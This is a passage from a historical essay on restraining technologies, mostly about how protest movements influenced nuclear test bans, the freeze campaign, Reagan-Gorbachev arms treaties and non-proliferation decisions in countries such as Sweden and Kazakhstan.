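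Alpaca also shows why an abandoned product is poor evidence about a whole field. The demonstration went offline, but the code and training data stayed public, and other people soon used the same method to build better models. Many of the suspended systems that Chappidi and Singh examined came back. Uber stopped testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest.

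Restraining a field means that nobody builds the technology, or at least nobody subject to the rules. When a single organisation drops a system, its rivals can continue and may even gain a customer. One survey respondent's organisation had tried to build its own large language model to compete with industry. It lacked the computing power and the data, so it bought an existing model, which was cheaper and easier. The survey counts this as an abandoned AI system, even though the organisation replaced it with another company's model.

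## Mass protest and nuclear arms control

Several governments thought their survival depended on nuclear weapons, whereas none thought this about spray cans or engineered soybeans. Protesters still tried twice to restrain nuclear weapons. In the 1950s and early 1960s they demanded an end to nuclear testing, and in the 1980s they demanded a freeze on the whole arms race. Treaties followed both campaigns, but historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to them.

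### Fallout and the test-ban movement

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, landed on a Japanese fishing boat called the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew later died. The explosion was one of 231 atmospheric tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents.

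The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts, especially about strontium-90, a radioactive element that gets into food. In 2001, long after campaigners had correctly warned of the danger, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

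Nuclear testing harmed people in peacetime, even those who lived nowhere near a bomb, so campaigners could protest against more than the threat of war. Thousands of scientists signed a petition for a test ban, which the reference publisher EBSCO counts among the influences on the eventual treaty. In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent Americans, that called on all countries to stop testing at once. In an interview from the oral history archive ADST (2016), the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky recalled "big demonstrations, especially in England, less so in this country".

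In May 1954, when President Dwight Eisenhower was considering a pause in nuclear testing, he was already worried about how the United States looked. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council. His officials disagreed with one another, and no pause followed. Protest made it harder to do nothing. In History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, admitting that the United States could not resist the pressure for arms limits without losing the goodwill of its allies and the support of many Americans.

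The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used that pressure in March 1958 by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop testing unilaterally, which made the United States look like the obstacle to a ban. Eisenhower's new science advisers were also telling him that the two sides could verify a ban. That autumn the three nuclear powers began a moratorium that lasted almost three years.

The testing moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later but held off atmospheric tests until the following spring, a delay that Wittner attributes to renewed protest. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The protest movement was large and well organised by then, but it couldn't prevent these tests.

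### Why the ban came in 1963, and why it was partial

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Burr and Montford find that the crisis made both governments keener on a test ban. Kennedy already had reason to want one, because he feared that many more countries would build nuclear weapons, and China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would discourage the Chinese or at least isolate them. Public opinion was one of several motives, and probably not the one he and his advisers discussed most.

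The obstacle to a complete test ban was verification. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev dropped his outright opposition to inspections and offered to allow two or three a year. Kennedy's officials had been asking for eight to ten. Kennedy was willing to accept five or six, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

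Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins then carried messages from Kennedy to Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963. In April Khrushchev was furious because he believed the Americans had gone back on an offer about inspections. After six hours he accepted that it was an honest misunderstanding, but said Kennedy had to make the next move. Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech that would change the tone of relations, and drafted part of it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

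The negotiators then stopped trying to ban underground tests. This removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and they reached agreement within weeks. Cousins ran a public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The American military chiefs had accepted the treaty, with conditions on further testing.

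Two officials gave the protesters considerable credit for the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, attributed it to "persistent pressure" from influential leaders and movements around the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. This seems fair as an account of the treaty's subject, but less so of its timing. Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, points out that Eisenhower had other ideas for arms control and wasn't drawn to a halt in testing. Protest in the United States and abroad pushed testing to the top of the arms control agenda. The Cuban crisis explains much better than protest why the leaders reached agreement in 1963, and the dispute over inspections explains why they agreed to only a partial ban.

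The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. It did not slow the arms race. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty, as testing moved underground. He argues that movements shrink when governments seem able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. The test-ban movement had brought together people who feared radioactive milk and people who wanted disarmament. Once the milk was safer, the supporters of disarmament lost most of their allies.

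### A freeze by both sides

Randall Forsberg started at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as a typist and became an arms control specialist. According to a book from Macmillan, she learned while she was there that the talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. The gap was so small that she began to wonder what the negotiators really wanted.

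By 1979 American peace groups were calling on the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. That December, Forsberg told them to ask the same of the Soviet Union, and predicted that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree". A two-sided freeze was harder to attack as surrender, and people could understand it without knowing anything about missiles. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would leave neither country behind. The *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which she and three peace groups published in April 1980, asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

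The freeze campaign passed its first test that November in western Massachusetts, where 59 of the 62 towns that voted on a freeze supported it, including most of those that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. The campaign then gained support because Reagan began a large military build-up and members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982. Some contemporary estimates were much lower, but it was the largest political rally the United States had seen. Wittner also reports that campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the United States and Soviet missions at the United Nations. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and all but Arizona approved it. He cites five polls from 1983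 in which an average of 72 per cent supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

Support for the freeze was broad but shallow. David Cortright, a former head of SANE writing for the Kroc Institute, says that 18 million people voted on the freeze in 1982 and 60 per cent were in favour, well below the figure in the polls. California approved it by only 52 per cent to 48. A *Newsweek* poll in March 1982 found 60 per cent in favour of a freeze, but 43 per cent of those surveyed had never heard of the campaign. People could tell a pollster that both sides should freeze their arsenals without giving anything up or committing themselves to vote against Reagan.

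### Four routes from protest to policy

Knopf joined the freeze campaign as a student and then wrote a doctoral thesis on whether such campaigns make any difference. In *Domestic Politics, Citizen Activism, and U.S. Nuclear Arms Control Policy* (1991), he identified four mechanisms by which activism can affect arms control:

- **Elections.** Activists and wider public opinion together make a policy costly at the polls.
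- **Elite debate.** Activism breaks up the consensus behind a president's policy or changes which coalition wins in Congress.
- **Bureaucratic politics.** Activists come up with ideas that some officials find useful in arguments with other officials.
- **Foreign governments.** Another state, especially the Soviet Union, takes up the activists' demands in its own appeals to the public.

All four were at work under Reagan. Elections worried the White House first. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans (quoted in Wittner). Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, feared its effect on the weapons budget and the 1984 election. He chaired a group responsible for countering the campaign, made up of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the military chiefs,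 the CIA and the government's information agency. He told them to speak against it in fourteen big media markets, with at least four appearances each in the next thirty days. The effort ran from spring 1982 to late spring 1983.

Reagan's language changed at about the same time. In a radio address on 17 April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters, "I'm with you." White House memos from those weeks treat the language as a tactic, though Reagan's views may have changed. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study based on the files in Reagan's presidential library, quotes an aide who argued in May that the administration should adopt the word "freeze" to "win the propaganda battle". Some conservatives thought the tactic was backfiring, and one of them, Terry Dolan, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

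Congress also put pressure on the administration through its control of spending. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles, a new long-range weapon with ten warheads each, and got 50. According to an essay by Wittner in the Boston Review, which draws on interviews with Reagan's officials, senators wanted evidence of serious negotiation before they would pay for even the smaller number. McFarlane said that winning their support "meant that you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". George Shultz, secretary of state from 1982, and Frank Carlucci, a later defence secretary, both said that the trouble over the MX pushed them towards an agreement on long-range weapons. The freeze campaign was not solely responsible for this pressure. People in Utah and Nevada didn't want the missiles there, and the House of Representatives approved money for the MX about a week after it passed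 a freeze resolution in May 1983. The Senate rejected the resolution.

The Reagan administration reportedly took one of its arms control proposals from the protesters. NATO had decided in 1979 to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe to match Soviet SS-20s, and huge crowds of Europeans were protesting. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who disliked arms control, proposed the "zero option", in which the Americans would cancel their missiles if the Soviets scrapped all of theirs. Thomas Graham, an official at the government's arms control agency, said the administration chose it because nobody thought the Soviets would accept. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that on the evening Reagan announced it, in November 1981, a State Department official told the British activist Mary Kaldor that they had taken the idea from her movement's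 banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

The European protesters failed to stop the deployment. The first missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. But the zero option was now official American policy, and the United States would find it awkward to withdraw the offer if a Soviet leader ever accepted it.

### Reagan in the autumn of 1983

That autumn, with demonstrations at their height in Europe, Reagan startled Shultz by suggesting that he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue. The remark supports both political pressure and Reagan's own convictions as explanations. He was reacting to pressure, since he wanted to deal with an "issue", but no adviser or pollster had suggested abolition, and the freeze campaign had asked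 for much less.

Reagan had also just seen *The Day After*, a film that shows a nuclear attack on Kansas. He watched it before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Nearly 100 million Americans saw it on 20 November 1983. Maar found a staff memo with 26 ideas for handling the broadcast. Officials decided not to dispute how horrific nuclear war would be, but to argue that Reagan's policies were the way to prevent it. Shultz made that case on air straight after the film.

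*The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, 1985) used surveys from before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found only modest effects on political attitudes. *Before and After The Day After* (William Adams and colleagues, 1986) reached a similar result. Most Americans already wanted a freeze and dreaded nuclear war, so there was little room for change. If the film mattered, it was probably through its effect on Reagan. That is difficult to test, because other things also frightened him in those months, including reports that Soviet officials had mistaken a NATO exercise in November for preparations to attack.

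In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the hosts present the documentary, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, as the "Day After for AI" they had long wanted. Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers, says that AI, unlike nuclear war, has no single obvious worst case to film.

In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in which he said he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". His campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, still considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" that summer. But Reagan won 49 of the 50 states, even though the Democrats had put the freeze in their platform.

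### Gorbachev and the physicists

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, as Khrushchev had done in 1958, and invited the Americans to join him. Reagan declined. One official objection was that nobody could be sure the Soviets weren't cheating underground, the same problem that had limited the 1963 treaty.

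A few scientists tried to remove that objection. *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by three of the participants. At a conference in Copenhagen in 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested that scientists set up their own privately funded laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (the group that had petitioned against CFCs), was working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly monitor both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement.

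American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July with their equipment. They and their Soviet colleagues set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site and later put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions are easier to tell apart from earthquakes at those frequencies. The teams also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried vibrations. Two years later the Soviet seismologists went to Nevada.

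Khrushchev had seen inspectors as spies, and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. But now an American environmental group was working beside a Soviet test site. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate didn't agree to a halt for another six years.

Unlike a march in Central Park, the project Cochran proposed depended on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev. Velikhov was an elite ally, meaning someone who advances a movement's aims from inside an institution. Gorbachev also met Western peace campaigners often, and he said in 1988 that his "new thinking" on foreign policy had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations and of movements of doctors and scientists.

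Those contacts may have mattered most in February 1987. A summit in Reykjavik the previous October had failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Gorbachev had insisted on settling every issue together, including SDI. Anti-nuclear activists advised him to deal with medium-range missiles separately, and Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, said the same at a forum in Moscow that February. According to notes from a Politburo meeting, Gorbachev then told his colleagues that they should separate the issues as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

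Gorbachev was more or less offering to accept the zero option, the Americans' own proposal. Shultz recalled that backing away from it by then would have been "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher admitted that she had gone along with it only because she hoped the Soviets would never accept. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, and George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991.

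### Wittner, Peterson and the other explanations

Wittner concludes that modern nuclear arms control measures "have resulted primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". In *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011), Jon Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Peterson also read the White House memos, and found that officials discussed how to beat the freeze campaign but rarely whether to adopt its policy. They tried to separate Catholic and evangelical supporters from the secular activists by talking about abortion and school prayer. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to organise the campaign, a claim the FBI didn't support. In his diary entry for the day of the New York rally, he complained about a bad film and didn't mention the crowd. The arms build-up continued, the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election,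 and in Peterson's view it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term.

Peterson is convincing about motive, but his contrast between domestic politics and foreign policy weakens Wittner's argument less than it seems to. Fear of losing votes is the first of Knopf's mechanisms, and a president who changes policy for that reason has still changed it. Peterson's detailed evidence also stops in March 1983, so it can't show what influenced Reagan or Gorbachev four years later. Wittner's evidence is weak for a different reason: he sympathised with the movement and relies heavily on what officials told him long afterwards. The officials' alarm is well documented, but a government can be alarmed by a campaign and still defeat it.

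Peterson and Maar both think Reagan announced SDI in March 1983 partly to undercut the freeze campaign. SDI gave him his own way to promise safety from nuclear war, and it worked politically. But it also wrecked the Reykjavik summit, so if the freeze campaign helped bring about SDI, it also helped create the main obstacle to the agreements it wanted.

Reagan's own beliefs explain part of what happened. In 1945, while still an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. Peterson thinks he never entirely gave up that hope. It had very little effect on policy in his first two years as president. Protesters can't have given him this conviction, but they may have made it useful to him. Knopf suggests that the freeze movement helped to "tease out" this side of him.

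Many conservatives credit the arms build-up. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked," Bush declared in 1992. They have a good argument for the 1987 treaty. The Soviets destroyed about 1,850 missiles under it and the Americans about 850, and the Americans had missiles to trade only because NATO had ignored the protesters and deployed them. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet SS-20s in place. But Gorbachev and two of his advisers denied that American strength had intimidated them, though they would probably have been reluctant to admit it. The build-up was also most intense from 1981 to 1984, when the Soviets conceded nothing.

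The Soviet economy was also in trouble. Western estimates put military spending at 15 per cent of national output or more, over twice the American share. The price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. These problems gave any Soviet leader a reason to want calmer relations with the West. Economic trouble doesn't explain why Gorbachev began with medium-range missiles, which cost little to keep, or why he let American scientists into Kazakhstan.

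Of the factors that led to a treaty, Gorbachev's choices seem the hardest to replace. Andropov faced the same American build-up, much the same economy and a far larger protest movement, but he walked out of the talks. The freeze campaign was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when no treaty was in sight, and had faded by the time Gorbachev made one possible. The protest years left an American offer that he could accept and a Congress unwilling to pay for missiles without negotiations.

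### What the freeze campaign can claim

The two governments never negotiated a freeze. The campaign also failed to stop the build-up, keep the missiles out of Europe or defeat Reagan. The United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines throughout the 1990s, so Wittner is wrong about deployment when he writes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. Stopping all three would have amounted to a freeze without a negotiated agreement.

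The best-supported claim is that protest made arms talks start earlier. Reagan's officials had meant to delay negotiations on long-range weapons until they had rebuilt the American arsenal. Knopf concludes that pressure from the freeze campaign led them to start talks sooner, in 1982, and to work out their proposals faster. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) supports this with a statistical analysis of the whole Cold War, which found that anti-nuclear protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. There were few such decisions to analyse, so the case studies matter at least as much as the statistics. Knopf also found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious bargaining started, but could help again when a treaty needed ratifying.

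The campaign also deserves some credit for the change in Reagan's public language and the cut to the MX. It contributed indirectly to the two treaties, though nobody can reliably measure how much. The European movement deserves more credit for the 1987 treaty, because the zero option was a response to its protests and used its slogan.

The campaign eventually got much of what Forsberg had asked for on testing. After years of lobbying by activists, and with the monitoring project as evidence that verification could work, Congress forced a halt to American tests in 1992. Bush reluctantly signed the law as part of a larger spending bill. By then, though, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the United States was no longer being asked to stop during an arms race. As of July 2026, according to von Hippel and colleagues, no nuclear-armed country except North Korea had conducted a nuclear test since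 1998.

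## Why fewer states have nuclear weapons than was forecast

The freeze campaigners wanted two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons to stop adding more. Most other governments had to decide whether to build any at all, and far more decided against it than experts had expected.

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. Kennedy said he kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling" that many more countries would otherwise get the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He had made a similar forecast in a 1960 debate with Richard Nixon (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

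| Kennedy's forecast | For | Nuclear states he expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | end of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The last column includes Israel from about 1967, although it has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974. Today there are nine nuclear states.

Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, describes it in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (2023). McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built one, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. His prediction that many others would follow as bombs became cheaper was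 much less accurate.

The gap between forecast and outcome doesn't show how much efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons achieved. Kennedy's warning was conditional, because he said there might be ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful". He was also arguing for a treaty, which gave him a reason to choose frightening numbers. The forecasts may have been poor, because many analysts assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. But some may have been wrong because people believed them and acted on them. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that fear of civilian reactors as a route to the bomb was partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Worried governments watched countries with reactors closely and threatened them with sanctions, which made a secret weapons programme easier to detect and more expensive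 to continue.

### How far countries got

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) compiled the dates when countries started and ended their nuclear efforts. He counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the paper's two publishers gives 16 launched programmes, not 17, in its summary. One of the 10 countries that acquired weapons, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them.

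By this count, 14 countries considered a programme but never launched one. Of the 17 that did launch one, 10 (nearly 60 per cent) ended up with weapons. Most of the governments that held back therefore did so before they had committed themselves by hiring scientists and building facilities.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on an unequal exchange. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, but they must not help others get them. Every other member gives up the option of having nuclear weapons, and in return may develop nuclear energy and can expect help with it. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but with no deadline. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

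The superpowers wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no mass movement campaigned for it on the scale of the marches against fallout. The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares its early form to "a white picket fence — more signal than barrier". France and China didn't join until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out. But membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. It now has 191 members.

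### Why governments held back

Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits the system of treaties and controls with containing the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states. Robichaud puts more weight on countries' own choices. He thinks most of them weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided they didn't want one. The two views overlap, because the controls affected what countries had to weigh. But the public has more room to act if Robichaud is right, because citizens can influence what their own government wants much more easily than what a foreign supplier will sell it.

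Allies of the United States had less need for a bomb because the Americans promised to defend them, and trying to build one could put that protection at risk. South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s after the Americans withdrew some of their troops, and dropped it when they warned him that he was endangering the whole alliance. Park didn't allow public debate about nuclear weapons, so protest can't explain his decision. The Soviet Union also restrained its allies, and consulted them even less. At most, American voters contributed by tolerating the cost of defending other countries.

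Superpower pressure also worked through trade. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes a market of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", who try to stop sales. When suppliers compete for customers, buyers can get sensitive technology. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union together prevented this, though she warns that the conditions for doing so may be eroding.

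A few states could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. Such material is an excludable input, meaning that a technology requires it and a few actors can withhold it from others. After India's test in 1974, officials from the main nuclear exporters met privately in London and agreed on rules for sensitive sales. The public had almost no part in these talks.

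Cost and technical difficulty stopped some countries. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment but never built a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea, however, showed that a poor country can succeed if its leaders are determined enough. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to in order to get a bomb. In a democracy, that attitude can be hard to sustain when voters would rather spend the money on things like pensions.

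Domestic politics gave the public its best chance to influence whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders whose power depends on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from building a bomb than leaders who have closed their economies. Argentina and Brazil fit this argument fairly well. Both had suspicious nuclear programmes under military rule, and in 1991 their civilian governments agreed to inspect each other. People in both countries contributed to this result by marching to end military rule, although few of them were protesting against the nuclear programmes.

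Finally, there is the norm against using nuclear weapons, which Nina Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines wars after 1945 in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons and did not, including Korea and Vietnam, where its immediate enemy posed no serious risk of nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald finds that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint, and that revulsion at the weapons, which anti-nuclear movements helped to spread, also held leaders back. There is good evidence that officials didn't invent the norm for their own convenience. The minutes of a March 1953 meeting record that Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed the "tabu" would somehow have to be destroyed.

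The public's attachment to the norm against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than her account suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. That norm is also different from a norm against owning nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks the two are closely related, since a weapon that nobody can decently use is less worth having. But nine governments more or less accept the norm against use without accepting the norm against ownership. The public's influence on ownership is easier to see in the South Pacific, where anger at French nuclear tests helped persuade governments to create a nuclear-free zone in 1985.

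### Sweden

Sweden is the best case for public influence on a decision not to build the bomb, because it was a rich democracy with the necessary scientists and no formal ally to protect it. Its defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. By the late 1950s they thought they could build one within several years, and the head of the armed forces openly wanted Sweden to do so. In 1957 polls, slightly more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it.

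Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build the bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards building it, while his foreign minister was firmly against it. In 1956 the party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, came out against the bomb. Writers and other public figures then formed the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, which held meetings and collected signatures. Either choice risked splitting the party, so Erlander put the decision off. In 1958 parliament refused to fund weapons development but paid for research into protection against nuclear attack. In practice, a good deal of that research would have been useful for designing a bomb.

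While the politicians waited, the case for a Swedish bomb got weaker. Building one would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and military leaders lost interest once they saw what they would have to give up. A small arsenal might also have drawn a Soviet attack on a country that hoped to stay out of any war. The United States refused to supply weapons and offered Sweden nuclear fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, which made producing plutonium at home less attractive. By the late 1960s most Swedes opposed the bomb. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

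The campaigners and their allies inside the party delayed the decision on the bomb without winning the argument in 1958. They made approval too politically damaging at the one time when it was likely, and the delay gave other reasons against the bomb time to accumulate. Cost might have ended the programme anyway, but Britain and France faced similar costs and went ahead. The women's federation probably mattered more than the Action Group, because Erlander could ignore a petition more easily than a large part of his own party.

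### Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, near where American seismologists set up their instruments in 1986. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two underground explosions there. Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known poet running for the new Soviet parliament, read out a statement about the leak on television instead of the poetry viewers expected. Thousands of people came to the meeting he called a few days later and founded a movement called Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. More than a million people signed its appeals.

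Soviet authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year and exploded no bombs at the site after October 1989. On 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, formally closed the site and credited the movement. Protest clearly had a large effect here, but political conditions also helped. Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections. Without those changes, Suleimenov would have had neither a broadcast nor a campaign. Nazarbayev had his own reasons to take up the cause, since it let him challenge Moscow on an issue where nearly all Kazakhs agreed with him. The movement couldn't end Soviet testing altogether, and in 1990 the military set off a bomb on an Arctic island instead.

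When the Soviet Union dissolved, Kazakhstan was left with about 1,400 long-range warheads. In 1992 President Nazarbayev, worried about Russia, suggested that Kazakhstan might remain a nuclear state for a while. But Moscow still controlled the launch codes, which limited his bargaining power. American diplomats pressed him to give the weapons up and offered security assurances. Two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had created a programme to pay for dismantling Soviet weapons, after experts who had worked with Soviet colleagues persuaded them of the danger. Nazarbayev also wanted Western investment in his country's oil fields. The last warheads left for Russia in 1995.

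Ukraine and Belarus provide a rough test of how much the protests contributed to Kazakhstan's disarmament. Both inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up at about the same time as Kazakhstan, for similar payments and assurances, but neither had a movement against a test site. Chernobyl did give people in both countries their own reasons to dislike anything nuclear. Still, the comparison suggests that diplomacy and money would probably have removed Kazakhstan's warheads without Nevada-Semipalatinsk, the movement whose protests closed the test site.

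### The case against calling it a success

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, the most recent first test listed in Wellerstein, *Proliferation, Nuclear*. If a treaty binds mostly the countries that were content to sign it, it is harder to credit it with changing their behaviour. Ukraine's experience also makes the bargain look worse. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have turned those weapons into a working deterrent, but other governments have surely noticed what happened.

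The number of nuclear states also doesn't show how many weapons they hold. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) gives estimates of 63,000 warheads at the peak in 1985 and about 12,500 by early 2024, about 9,400 of them in active military stockpiles. That is a large reduction, but the remaining warheads could still destroy a great many cities. By outside estimates, China roughly doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads.

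Luck also contributed to this record. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. If either incident had gone differently, few people would now cite nuclear weapons as an example of successful restraint.

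Governments have also used military force to prevent proliferation. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and more recently Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear facilities in Iran. Force can make the problem worse. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the 1981 strike led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to end a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Anyone who cites non-proliferation as a model has to count these episodes among its harms.

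### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries with no agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed two days later in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while talks began.

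Those six months went by without serious talks. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). Both accounts rely on Russian officials, who have an interest in blaming Washington, but the two countries had not agreed on a new treaty.

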